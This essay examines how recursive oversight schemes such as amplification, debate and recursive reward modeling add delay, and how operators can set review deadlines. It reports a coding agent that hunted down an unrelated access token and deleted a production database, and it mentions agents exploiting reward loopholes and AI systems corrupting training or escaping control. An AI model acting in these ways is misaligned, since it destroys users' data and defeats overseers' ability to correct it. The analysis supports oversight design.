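# The time cost of recursive oversight: how amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling turn depth into delay

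## What recursive oversight is and where it makes people wait

Recursive oversight is a family of methods for judging AI outputs that are too hard for a person to judge unaided. The overseer, which can be a person, a model or both together, breaks a hard judgment into easier ones and hands some of them to other AI models, which may break them up again. Researchers proposed the three best-known versions (amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling) in 2018, mainly as ways to train models. Each split or round of argument takes time. The delay may matter little during training, but it matters a great deal when an AI agent is about to change a system that people are using.

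In April 2026 PocketOS, a small company that runs a platform for car rental firms, gave a coding agent a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of a system kept for testing. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) reports that the agent ran into mismatched credentials, decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, and searched for an access token until it found one in an unrelated file. The volume held the company's production database. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an incident monitor, reports that the deletion took nine seconds and the outage lasted 30 hours. Nobody had a chance to step in, because Railway, the hosting provider, immediately ran any authenticated delete request sent through its programming interface, according to the company's own account (Abdelwahab,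 *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). People using the dashboard had 48 hours to undo the same action. Railway says it later recovered all the data.

If a reviewer had needed to approve the agent's one-line command, they would have had to look up what the volume held, because the command identified it only by a string of characters. The decision would then have been easy and taken a few minutes. If the agent had instead proposed a rewrite of several thousand lines of the same company's access controls, a reviewer might not have been able to tell in a few minutes, or at all, whether the change was safe. Recursive oversight is meant for cases like this, where waiting for review starts to become a problem.

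### Why a person cannot simply check the output

Some outputs are too hard for a person to judge because of their subject matter. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, give machine code, corporate networks and the internal activations of a neural network as examples. They also include actions with delayed effects, such as introducing a new gene into an ecosystem, because the evidence arrives long after the judgment is due. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, use the phrase "beyond human scale" for tasks that one person can neither perform nor understand well enough to judge, such as managing the security of a large computer network.

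Other outputs look fine but contain a flaw too subtle for the human judge to notice. A second model could point out the flaw, but the judge would then have to decide whether it is real. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) observes that the second model's claim can itself be flawed, as can any criticism of that claim, and so on.

Speed is a separate problem that affects even competent reviewers. Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that code review used to keep pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. But agents now produce a thousand lines in less time than a person needs to read a paragraph.

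### Amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling

Christiano and colleagues, then at OpenAI, proposed amplification in October 2018. A person receives a question, thinks of a subquestion that would help, and passes it to a copy of the model. After seeing the answer, the person asks another subquestion, and after a fixed number of them answers the original question. In a step called distillation, the model then trains on the question and the final answer, so that it learns to give directly what the person and the copies produced together. In the next round the improved model answers the subquestions, and each quick answer replaces a whole tree of earlier subquestions. The experiments covered five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a graph. A hand-coded algorithm took the person's place, so the results are evidence that the training can work but not that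 people can split up messy real questions.

Irving and colleagues, also at OpenAI, had proposed debate in May 2018. Two models each state an answer and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information, and that model wins while the other loses. In their example, the models debate where to go on vacation, with Alice choosing Alaska and Bob choosing Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped at Alice's objection would have ruled out Bali for a bad reason. The debate stays short because it follows only one path through a very large tree of possible arguments, but each statement answers the one before it, so the turns cannot all happen at once. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder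 than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues call an empirical question. Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits and a weak classifier as the judge. When the classifier saw six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modeling in November 2018. In ordinary reward modeling, people give feedback on an agent's behavior, a separate model learns to predict that feedback, and its predictions become the reward that trains the agent. The recursive version starts with an agent trained on a task people can evaluate themselves. That agent then helps people evaluate a second agent on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on. For example, a person training an agent to write fantasy novels would normally have to read each novel in full. With recursive reward modeling, agents trained earlier could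 summarize the plot, check the grammar and assess the prose, and the person would use their reports to rate the novel. The proposal describes a research direction rather than a tested system, and it leaves open whether one agent's mistakes grow larger in the next.

### Three different delays

People who call these schemes slow or fast may be thinking of different waits. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) distinguish a training method, which makes honesty the best policy for a model, from a mechanism that catches a false statement or a bad action while the model is in use. An hour-long debate adds an hour to a user's wait if the request depends on the verdict, but adds nothing if it took place during training.

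**Judging delay** is the time between an agent proposing an action and a verdict on it. The original design of debate has hardly any, because after training the models can state their answers and stop, as Irving and colleagues note. The delay appears when an operator runs the scheme as a live check, and the operator must then choose who waits.

In a blocking review, the action waits for the verdict. Railway's built-in agent, for example, stages every destructive operation until the user has looked at it. After an interruption to one of Amazon's cloud services in December 2025, the company's remedies included mandatory peer review for production access, which makes sense under either account of the cause. TechTarget relays a Financial Times report, based on anonymous sources, that a coding agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", while Amazon blames misconfigured access controls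 and says the interruption affected a single service in one of its 39 regions.

In later review, the action goes ahead and someone examines it afterwards. Railway (2026) announced on May 1 that volumes deleted through its API would stay recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted in the dashboard already did. A reviewer who needs an hour can do nothing about a nine-second deletion that is irreversible, but has ample time to undo one that stays recoverable for 48 hours. Some harm still occurs, since a deleted database is presumably offline until someone restores it. Later review avoids the delay that blocking imposes on every action, including the good ones, but a bad action does damage for as long as the review takes.

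**Labeling delay** is the time needed to produce one training label, meaning one judgment for a model to learn from. It can last several years, as in Christiano and colleagues' example of judging economic policy by watching growth. When a judgment takes only minutes, many people can work on separate labels at the same time, so nobody has to wait for a particular one. In the toy experiments, amplification needed tens of thousands of example decompositions. If people had spent one minute on each of 10,000 examples, the work would have taken about 167 hours, or about two working days for ten people. Both OpenAI proposals also reduce the human share of this work by training a model to predict what the person would say.

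**Correction delay** is the time between discovering a fault in a model and putting a corrected model back in use. It includes collecting new labels, further training, testing and release. The old model keeps acting during this time unless the operator withdraws it. Leike and colleagues describe a version of this problem during training. In preliminary experiments with a frozen reward model, agents learned to exploit loopholes that could not be closed without new feedback. They recommend collecting feedback while the agent trains. None of the three 2018 proposals estimates the correction delay for a deployed model. Changing the model's surroundings can be much quicker. Within a week of the PocketOS deletion, Railway announced a fix that did not involve the model.

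Confusing these delays leads to bad conclusions. A model that learned last month from debates that each took a human judge an hour can now answer in seconds, so the judging time is not an objection to using it. But its quick answers don't show that anyone could correct it by tomorrow.

### Delay, work and throughput

The time cost of oversight can be measured as latency, work or throughput. Wall-clock latency, or delay, is the time from asking for a judgment to receiving it. Work is the total processing time of all the steps, even when some run at the same time. Throughput is the number of judgments a system finishes per minute or per day.

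Take four machines that review proposed software changes, where each change needs four checks of ten seconds (the figures are invented). In one arrangement the machines share every change. One machine spends five seconds dividing up the job, all four run a check at the same time, and one spends five seconds combining the results while the others stand idle. In the other arrangement each machine takes a whole change and runs the four checks in a row, with nothing to divide or combine. With a steady supply of changes, the results are these:

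| Arrangement | Delay per change | Work per change | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four machines share each change | 20 seconds | 50 seconds | 3 a minute |
| Each machine takes a whole change | 40 seconds | 40 seconds | 6 a minute |

Going from sharing to whole doubles throughput and saves work, but every answer takes twice as long. The switch should suit an operator with a large backlog of harmless changes. An operator who has only 30 seconds to stop a bad change would get the answer too late. The 20-second figure also leaves out time spent in the queue. If five changes arrive every minute and the machines finish only three, the backlog keeps growing, and changes soon spend longer in the queue than under review.

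More hardware can reduce delay without reducing work, but only down to the time taken by the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. In a rare measurement, Christiano and colleagues found that training with amplification took about twice as much computation per question as ordinary supervised learning from correct answers, but the same wall-clock time, because a second worker generated the training data in parallel. They measured a whole training run on toy problems, not the delay for a single judgment.

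### Counting tokens instead of seconds

A language model writes its output one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and in the usual method each new token depends on the ones before it. The time to write an answer is therefore roughly

delay ≈ number of output tokens × time per token.

At an illustrative 20 milliseconds per token, a 600-token verdict takes 12 seconds. Token counts are a convenient way to compare debates of different lengths because anyone with a transcript can count tokens, even without access to the hardware.

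Only tokens along the chain of dependent steps count toward the delay. If four copies of a model write 600 tokens each at the same time, the 2,400 tokens take 48 seconds of work but add only 12 seconds of delay. The time per token also varies with the model, the hardware and the number of other requests the machine is serving. The model also has to process its input before it writes anything, which can take noticeable time when the input is a long document.

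Tool calls make token counts an even worse guide to time. A reviewing model may write thirty tokens to start a set of software tests and then wait four minutes for the results. A request waiting in a queue produces no tokens. Human steps can take far longer than everything else. Lee (2026), in *The Gaps Agent-Scale Engineering Just Exposed*, imagines an agent that finishes a task in 20 minutes and a proposed change that then waits three days for review. The agent's work takes less than half a percent of the total time, so doubling the model's writing speed would make no noticeable difference.

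The example is hypothetical, but software teams already face this pressure. Lee reports that the number of changes Anthropic merges into its code each day rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. In November the company released a test version of a set of agents that review proposed changes. *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* (Smith, 2026) presents them as an answer to the review queue, which has become the new constraint on software teams. Lee warns, however, that a review bot might just move the queue to the automated tests that come next.

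Most papers on recursive oversight do not report times in seconds. According to Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, earlier debate experiments measured how accurate the judge became. They propose measuring the gap between an agent's score when it argues for the true answer and its score when it argues for the false one. Neither measure includes time. The theoretical papers count operations. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) counts the steps of computation that an honest debater must simulate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits of a debate that the judge must inspect but leaves out the length of the transcript, so a debate can score very well and still take a long time to write. To get a figure in seconds, an operator has to time each kind of step on the system in question and work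 out which steps must wait for which.

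## How long a decision can wait

An operator can find a review's delay by timing each step. To judge whether that delay is acceptable, the operator also needs a deadline, the latest a verdict can arrive and still leave time to act on it. The deadline depends on the decision and its circumstances, so the operator can work it out before choosing an oversight scheme.

### Setting the deadline

An operator can start with four questions:

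1. How fast does the situation change? A verdict based on a share price from a minute ago may no longer apply.
2. How fast does harm accumulate? Dividing the largest acceptable loss by the loss per minute gives the number of minutes available.
3. Can anyone undo the harm, and until when? If it becomes permanent at a known moment, the verdict has to come before then.
4. What happens by default if no verdict arrives? This fallback action determines what a late verdict costs.

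The speed of change, the growth of harm and the point of no return each set a time limit. The time available for review is the shortest of these limits, minus the time it takes to notice the problem and carry out the verdict.

Suppose an online shop installs a faulty software release and loses $1,000 a minute (the figures are invented). The owner will accept a loss of $10,000, which allows ten minutes. Monitoring takes two minutes to raise an alarm and restoring the old version takes three, so a reviewer has five minutes to decide whether the release is to blame. Suppose the fault also charges customers twice, and payments become final at noon. If the release went out at 11:54, the shop has only six minutes in total, which leaves one for the review.

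In a blocking review, the harm comes from waiting. If the release repairs a fault that costs $1,000 a minute, every minute spent checking it costs $1,000. An operator therefore has to ask the second question twice, once about the action going ahead wrongly and once about it not going ahead.

### What a late answer is worth

Engineers of real-time systems, where a correct result can still fail by arriving late, classify deadlines by what happens when they are missed. Kirner (2014), in *Ingredients for the Specification of Mixed-Criticality Real-Time Systems*, calls a deadline firm if a late result has no value, hard if missing it can also do damage, and soft otherwise. Each type corresponds to a curve of value against time. In the table, a verdict arrives at time t and is worth v if it meets the deadline d.

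| Deadline | Value after d | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | Falls gradually, for instance as v × (1 − (t − d)/w), reaching 0 at d + w | Comments on a draft that its author is still revising |
| Firm | 0 | Approval of a purchase after the offer has expired |
| Hard | −c, where c is the damage | An order to cool a reactor that has already overheated |

Real curves can combine these shapes. Kirner's main example is flat at first, slopes down as the safety margin shrinks, and drops below zero at a critical point. He notes that designers usually put the deadline at the end of the flat part, which leaves a margin before any damage.

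When a verdict loses value gradually, there is no obvious point at which to set its deadline. *Adaptive Time-Critical Resource Management Using Time/Utility Functions* (Ravindran, Li and colleagues, 2004) describes a scheduling method that sets the deadline where the value falls below a chosen share of its maximum, such as 90%. If the value falls steadily to zero over an hour, a 90% threshold puts the deadline at six minutes. The paper also distinguishes urgency from importance. A verdict on a trivial log entry may be due in a second, while a verdict on deleting a database can wait an hour.

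The fallback often determines whether a deadline is firm or hard. If a chemical plant closes a valve whenever no verdict arrives, a late verdict may waste a batch, but if the valve stays open, a late verdict may cause an explosion. Sources define "hard" differently. *Time/Utility Functions*, an introduction to these curves, gives a result that arrives after a "hard" deadline the value 0, which makes it a firm deadline in Kirner's terms.

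### When correction can come later

Sometimes no single decision needs a timely verdict, because each mistake does little harm and the operator can retrain the model. Christiano, who co-wrote the amplification proposal, calls such a situation low-stakes. He means that people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

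The formal version has three quantities:

- T is the number of decisions the AI makes, one after another.
- ρ is the most that one decision can cost: the largest difference in expected utility between two possible outputs, if the AI behaves well at every later step.
- k is the lag, counted in decisions. Training can take in everything up to decision t before the model has to make decision t + k.

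The goal is for the AI's total utility to fall short of an aligned model's (one that does what its overseers want) by at most

O(ρk√T).

The O means "up to a constant factor", and ρk is the most damage the model can do before it is corrected. Suppose the model meets a new kind of case and starts getting it wrong. The first mistake provides the evidence for retraining, but the retrained model takes over only k decisions later. Each decision in between can do at most ρ damage, so together they can do at most ρk.

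The factor √T allows for the model having to adapt again as its inputs change. It grows more slowly than the number of decisions, T, so the permitted shortfall per decision, ρk/√T, shrinks as T grows. With 100 times as many decisions, the total permitted shortfall is ten times as large, and the permitted shortfall per decision is a tenth as large.

Suppose retraining takes one day. Then k is 24 for a system that makes one decision an hour and 86,400 for a system that makes one a second. If the worst possible decision costs $10, the damage before correction is at most $240 in the slow system and $864,000 in the fast one, even though the worst single decision costs the same in both.

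The fast system also has to run much longer before the bound gives any assurance. A model that made the worst choice every time would lose ρT, so the bound guarantees something better than the worst case only when k√T is less than T, which means T must be greater than k². Leaving aside the constant factor, this takes 576 decisions, or 24 days, in the slow system and about 7.5 billion decisions, or 237 years, in the fast one. The bound is only an upper limit, so the fast system might do far better, but an operator could not rely on the formula to show it.

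Christiano's argument assumes a perfect objective, meaning that the trainer can compute the true value of every output, which he says nobody can hope to do. He works through the case k = 1 and expects longer lags to behave similarly. Exact bounds on regret, the shortfall against the comparison model, also need convex losses, which are shaped like a bowl, so that always stepping downhill leads to the lowest point. Neural networks have no such guarantee. Christiano has no proof for them but expects a similar result, because a failure to find the best model would hold back the aligned model too. He would change his mind if experiments went the other way.

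The assumption fails if one action can destroy most of what is at stake, because ρ is then too large for any retraining schedule to make ρk acceptable. It also fails if AI systems can quickly corrupt the training process or take resources out of human control, because nobody could then make the correction. Low stakes do not guarantee safety, either. Christiano describes a world in which safeguards make every big change slow, yet things get worse through thousands of small steps that people don't understand. Overseers there have plenty of time, but they still need a way to recognize a bad step.

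An operator can reduce ρk by lowering either factor. Making actions reversible lowers ρ. Railway's 48-hour recovery period does this for deleted volumes, as long as someone reviews deletions more often than every two days. Slowing the system down lowers k. With a one-day lag, limiting a system from one decision a second to one a minute cuts k from 86,400 to 1,440.

### Real settings, from milliseconds to months

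The same multiplication applies to a system that someone can switch off, where k is the number of decisions made before anyone notices the fault and stops the system. The time available in the settings below ranges from less than a second to months. These times are rough judgments based on the cases that follow.

| Setting | Time for a verdict | Cost of waiting | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic trading | Milliseconds or less | The price moves | Reject the order |
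| Automated laboratory | Seconds to a minute | The process runs past its limit | Reject the sample |
| Network intrusion | Minutes | The attacker takes more data | Cut off the machine or account |
| Software deployment | Hours or days | A repair or feature comes late | Keep the old version |
| Policy advice | Days or longer | The existing problem continues | Keep the existing rules |

**Electronic trading.** The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, published a calculation of this kind in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). In its example, a faulty program places 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody detects the problem for two minutes, the program places 120,000 orders worth $720 million. Here k would be 120,000. ρ would be $6,000 if the full value of each order were lost, but the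 loss would normally be a fraction of that.

Brokers route such orders in milliseconds or even microseconds. At the illustrative speed of 20 milliseconds per token, a language model would hardly have begun its verdict in that time. Because orders move so fast, the SEC requires brokers to use automated checks that reject an order before it reaches the market if it exceeds limits on credit, price or size. People deliberate beforehand, when they choose the limits.

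European guidance is similar. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), nonbinding advice from the EU's markets regulator, distinguishes hard blocks, which traders must not be able to override, from soft blocks, which warn them at lower thresholds. It recommends requiring traders to take an active step, such as entering the order again, to dismiss a soft block. Traders therefore have time to think about a borderline order, while hard blocks stop extreme orders immediately.

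The trading firm Knight Capital lacked adequate checks of this kind on August 1, 2012. According to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight's automated router sent millions of orders to the market while processing 212 small customer orders. In about 45 minutes it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million, an average of roughly $10 million a minute.

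When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But nothing connected the limit to the router, so exceeding it did not stop the orders. The monitoring tool did not display the limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The staff also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, so they looked for the cause while it kept trading. At $10 million a minute, even a good review would have cost about $100 million if it took ten minutes.

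Trading firms have a fast fallback. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) requires alerts within five seconds of an unexpected event and a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all unexecuted orders. Cancelling orders limits further damage but does not reverse completed trades. By the time Knight stopped, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owed about $3.15 billion of other shares.

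**Software deployment.** Knight had plenty of time to check the software release that led to its loss. It started installing the new code on July 27, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, which kept an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the part that told this function when to stop, and had not retested the function. The first of 97 automated emails mentioning it went out at about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, almost an hour and a half before the market opened. Nobody acted on them.

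A reviewer could have spent hours comparing the eight servers before August 1, and the SEC concludes that a simple double-check could have prevented the loss. Once the market opened, the reviewer would have had only seconds to make the same comparison. Oversight that is too slow to check individual orders may still be fast enough to check the program that sends them.

Keeping the old version is a good fallback if it works, since waiting to deploy then usually does little harm. Waiting does more harm when the new version closes a security hole that attackers already use. Going back to an old version can also be dangerous. Knight's staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old function on those servers as well.

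**Automated laboratories.** In a laboratory, the process under way can limit how long a decision can wait. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) gives the examples of a reaction that must be stopped after 35 seconds and of strict intervals between operations on live cells. In the paper's simulated laboratory, a language model decides whether to accept a sample, and the system rejects the sample if no valid answer arrives by the deadline. The deadlines ranged from 2.1 to 60 seconds.

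Barazandeh and colleagues score accepting a good sample as +1, accepting a bad one as −1 and rejecting either as 0, minus a tiny penalty for removing the sample. A late answer can therefore lose a good sample but does no further damage. They call the deadline hard, but in Kirner's terms it is firm, because the fallback of losing the sample is safe. That fallback would be less acceptable if the sample were irreplaceable, such as tissue from a patient.

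**Network intrusion.** How long a decision can wait depends on how fast the intruder moves, and intruders are getting faster. Microsoft warns that AI has cut the time attackers need after breaking in to minutes (Coker, 2026, *Microsoft: AI Cuts Post-Compromise Attack Time to Minutes*). *Almost half of ransomware victims have data stolen* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that these victims lose the data before they detect the intrusion. Detection takes up all the time they have, so none is left for a review, however fast.

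Backups can restore files that an attacker has encrypted, but the theft of a file can't be undone. As a quick and mostly reversible fallback, defenders can cut off the suspicious machine or account and investigate afterwards. If the alarm is false, cutting off one laptop wastes an employee's morning, but cutting off a server that holds a hospital's patient records could do more harm than the suspected attack.

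**Policy advice.** The SEC's own decision on its trading rule could wait. The agency proposed the rule in January 2010, received 47 comment letters and adopted the rule in November. Brokers had until July 2011 to comply with most of it. A three-day review of the proposal would have added about 1% to the time between proposal and adoption. The existing rules stayed in force meanwhile as a fallback, but they left open the gap that the SEC wanted to close. On May 6, 2010, while the SEC was still considering the proposal, share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes before recovering. The SEC cites that fall as an example of how quickly markets can move, but does not blame the gap for it.

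### Why the system cannot always stop and wait

If review is slow, an operator could make the system halt until the verdict arrives. This is reasonable for most software releases and much policy advice, because little changes during the wait. It works less well when the situation keeps changing. A chemical reaction continues while a model reasons about it, and a trading firm that stops sending orders is still exposed to price changes in what it already owns.

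Self-driving cars show how stopping can cause problems. On December 20, 2025, a power failure hit nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes request a confirmation check before going on. They crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but so many cars requested checks at about the same time that a backlog formed, and the delays added to congestion on already overloaded streets. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars standing in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

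When one car waits a few seconds at an intersection for confirmation, it is being cautious and causes almost no disruption. The disruption grows when a power failure makes many cars uncertain at once and they all wait. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a center at Stanford Law School, points to the weakness of treating each vehicle as independent rather than as part of a larger system. An operator who plans to have cars halt when uncertain should therefore estimate how much disruption one halt causes and how many halts the same event could cause.

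A stopped car can safely wait for hours if it is parked, but not for even a minute if it is standing in an intersection. As the outage went on, Waymo paused its service and directed its cars to pull over and park, which kept them out of the way of emergency vehicles. The company has since begun giving its cars more information about outages so that they cross dark intersections more decisively. They will presumably ask for fewer confirmations, so part of the time saved will come from doing fewer checks.

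## From depth to delay in amplification

Of the three schemes, amplification is the easiest to time, because its questions and subquestions form a tree.

Suppose a coding agent proposes rewriting a company's access controls, and a model has to judge whether the change is safe. The model splits the question into four narrower ones, such as whether the new code lets in anyone who should stay out and whether the company could reverse the change. It splits each of those into four, and then does so once more, which produces 64 questions simple enough to answer directly, such as whether one function checks a password's expiry date. The model then combines the answers four at a time until it reaches a verdict.

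This example review has a branching factor of 4 and a depth of 3, meaning that questions split three times before the model answers them directly. The example uses an invented time of 10 seconds for each split, each combination and each final answer.

### Drawing the review as a graph

We can compute the delay by drawing a dot for each step and an arrow from one step to another wherever the second cannot start until the first has finished. The work is the total time of all the steps, and the critical path is the slowest route along the arrows.

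The example review has 21 splits (1 + 4 + 16), 64 final answers and 21 combinations, which makes 106 steps and 1,060 seconds of work. Every route from the first split to the last combination passes through three splits, one final answer and three combinations, so the critical path is seven steps, or 70 seconds.

The same figures follow from a recurrence, a formula that gives the time for one depth in terms of the depth below. Let T(d) be the time for a review of depth d, and let b be the branching factor. T(0) is the time to answer a final piece. If a single worker does everything in sequence,

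T(d) = split + combine + b × T(d − 1).

Each extra level multiplies the earlier time by b, so the total grows exponentially with depth. If all the subquestions can run at the same time, the review waits for only one of these equally long branches:

T(d) = split + combine + T(d − 1).

Each extra level now adds a fixed amount, so the delay grows linearly.

| Depth | Work, or delay with one worker | Critical path, or delay with unlimited workers |
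|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 1 | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 2 | 260 seconds | 50 seconds |
| 3 | 1,060 seconds | 70 seconds |

A fourth level would add 53 minutes of work but only 20 seconds to the critical path.

### When one question depends on the last answer

The parallel formula holds only if the model can write all four subquestions before it sees any answers. In Christiano and colleagues' 2018 procedure, however, the person chooses each subquestion after seeing the previous answer, so the subquestions must be answered one at a time. If the 10 seconds of splitting are four choices of 2.5 seconds each, the example review takes the full 1,060 seconds, however many machines are available.

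The chain mattered less in their training runs because the model answered each subquestion directly and each training example contained only one level of splitting. In a live check that runs the whole tree, the chain adds delay at every level.

Many reviews fall somewhere in between. A reviewer might ask two questions together, read the answers and then ask two more. If every split needs r such rounds, the delay with unlimited workers is

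T(d) = split + combine + r × T(d − 1).

The example review takes 220 seconds with two rounds at every level, and 120 seconds with two rounds at the top level only. The delay grows exponentially with depth whenever r is greater than 1, even with unlimited hardware.

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), an early OpenAI project, shows how dependence between tasks can make even a shallow tree take longer. OpenAI trained a model to summarize whole novels. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and continued until one summary remained, typically three levels above the passages.

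A passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense without the beginning, so the model also read earlier summaries from the same level. It therefore had to finish summarizing one passage before starting the next. A book with 200 passages needs roughly 224 summaries in all, and about 203 of them must be written one after another. If the model didn't read the earlier summaries, the longest chain would contain only four.

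### With a limited number of workers

The delay equals the critical path L only if there are enough workers, meaning machines or people that each do one step at a time. With m workers, the delay is also at least W/m, where W is the total work. In the example review, W is 1,060 seconds, so eight workers need at least 1,060 / 8 = 132.5 seconds.

Ronald Graham proved an upper limit in 1969. He, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding the Response Time of DAG Tasks Using Long Paths*, state it as

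delay ≤ L + (W − L)/m.

For eight workers this gives 70 + 990/8, or about 194 seconds.

The bound follows from tracing a chain of steps back from the last combination to the first split, at each point choosing the step that the current one waited for longest. The steps in this chain take at most L in total. Whenever none of them is running, the next one is ready but has no free worker, so all m workers must be busy with steps outside the chain. The chain is therefore delayed by at most the total time of all steps outside it, divided by m. If the chain is shorter than L, more work lies outside it, but the chain's running time plus its delay still cannot exceed the bound.

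The bound holds for any schedule, as long as the workers are interchangeable and none is idle while a step is ready. In *CS 598CSC*, lecture notes on approximation algorithms, Chekuri and Kim (2009) show that any such schedule takes less than twice as long as the best possible one.

The bound is often too pessimistic, as He and colleagues point out, because it ignores work that other machines do while the critical path is running. In the example review, eight workers who go through the tree level by level need 160 seconds. No other order is faster. So few steps are ready in the first two and last two ten-second periods that the workers can complete only ten steps in those four periods combined, and the remaining 96 steps keep all eight workers busy for another 120 seconds.

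An operator can also turn the formula around to find how many workers guarantee a deadline D:

m ≥ (W − L)/(D − L).

The online shop that had five minutes to judge a faulty release would need five workers for a review of this size. With a two-minute deadline, it would need 20. If it had only one minute before payments became final at noon, no number of workers would be enough, because the critical path takes 70 seconds.

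These guarantees require an upper limit on how long each step takes. A call to a language model may have no such limit, so the operator has to set a timeout and decide what happens when a call exceeds it. The workers must also be available for this review rather than busy with other urgent ones.

### Waiting for the slowest call

So far every final answer has taken exactly 10 seconds. Real calls vary in duration, so a combination step that needs all its answers has to wait for the slowest one. Engineers call the delay of unusually slow calls tail latency.

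If each call has a probability p of being slow, and calls are slow independently of one another, the probability that at least one of n calls is slow is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose one call in 100 takes 60 seconds instead of 10. The average call takes only half a second longer, but the chance that at least one call is slow rises from 4% with four calls to 47% with the 64 final pieces of the example review. Nearly half the reviews would then take at least 120 seconds instead of 70. To keep that share at 1%, only about one call in 6,400 could be slow.

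When the independence assumption fails, the operator may be better or worse off. If an overloaded server slows many calls at once, fewer reviews contain a slow call, but those that do may be slow at every level.

A timeout limits how long a slow call can delay the review. If the operator stops waiting for a final answer after 20 seconds and continues without it, a slow call adds only 10 seconds to the review, but 47% of verdicts rest on incomplete evidence. If the operator restarts the call instead and the second attempt takes the usual 10 seconds, the review takes 90 seconds and includes every answer.

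Calls that fail outright have a similar effect. If one final answer in ten comes back unusable after 10 seconds and the system must ask again, almost every review of 64 pieces includes at least one retry. In nearly half of these reviews, at least one piece fails twice, which adds at least 20 seconds.

### People at the nodes

Wu and colleagues timed the people working on the book project. People took about 2.5 minutes to read a single passage and another 4 minutes to write a summary. Once they had read it, choosing the better of two model summaries took 1.5 minutes. Across the tree, writing a summary generally took 10 to 15 minutes, as did making a set of three comparisons.

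Reading a whole book took a person more than 12 hours on average, and summarizing it took over an hour more. Splitting the job among people would not necessarily save time. The 224 summaries would take 37 hours of work at 10 minutes each. If about 200 people could summarize their passages independently, the four levels would take 40 minutes. If each of them had to wait for the previous summary, the job would take about 34 hours, well over twice as long as one person took to read the book. These totals are calculated from the measured times, since nobody ran the whole tree by hand.

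In the actual project, a model wrote the lower summaries, and a person wrote or compared summaries at one point in the tree. This cut the person's time per judgment by a factor of more than 50. But they judged a higher summary only against the summaries beneath it, not against the book. If those summaries left out a murder, the person could not notice. Wu and colleagues say that letting people consult the original text might have helped with accumulating errors.

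Ought, a nonprofit that studied how to divide up reasoning, planned for people at every node. In a 2018 presentation on the idea, which it called factored cognition, Ought suggested limiting each person to about 15 minutes on a question and passing each subquestion to someone else. A chain of four people who each used the full time would take an hour. The 15 minutes is a design limit rather than a measurement.

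In the example review, one person's step can account for most of the delay. If someone spends 10 minutes on the last combination, the critical path rises from 70 seconds to 11 minutes, and faster models could save at most one of those minutes. If people do every split and every combination at 10 minutes each, the critical path takes an hour. The human work adds up to seven hours, so a reviewer working alone would need most of a working day.

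### Measured delays when models call themselves

The closest recent measurements come from recursive language models, which answer questions about texts too long for a model to read reliably in one go. Their calls form a tree similar to amplification's, although they are not oversight schemes. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the text in a programming environment, where the model writes short programs that inspect the text, split it and call a model on the pieces. The operator sets a maximum depth for these calls.

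Zhang and colleagues' software ran all calls one after another, which they report made the experiments slow. In one example, a program took 77 seconds to sort 787 questions into categories in batches of 100. Each of the eight batches took about 10 seconds, so running them in parallel might have taken little more than 10 seconds in total. The slowest 5% of runs took extremely long, mainly because of long sequences of calls. The researchers recommend timeouts for such cases and parallel calls in general.

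Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated part of this work with other models and timed different depths. On a simple task, finding one phrase in a long text, the model DeepSeek v3.2 produced these results:

| Maximum depth | Average time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No recursion | 3.6 seconds | 100% |
| 1 | 89.3 seconds | 85% |
| 2 | 344.5 seconds | 70% |

Another model, Kimi K2, averaged as much as 545.5 seconds at depth 2. Wang describes the growth as exponential. The figures fit the sequential recurrence, but three data points are too few to establish the shape of the curve, and the number of calls was not fixed. Each condition was run only once, on 20 questions, and the times include delays at the companies hosting the models.

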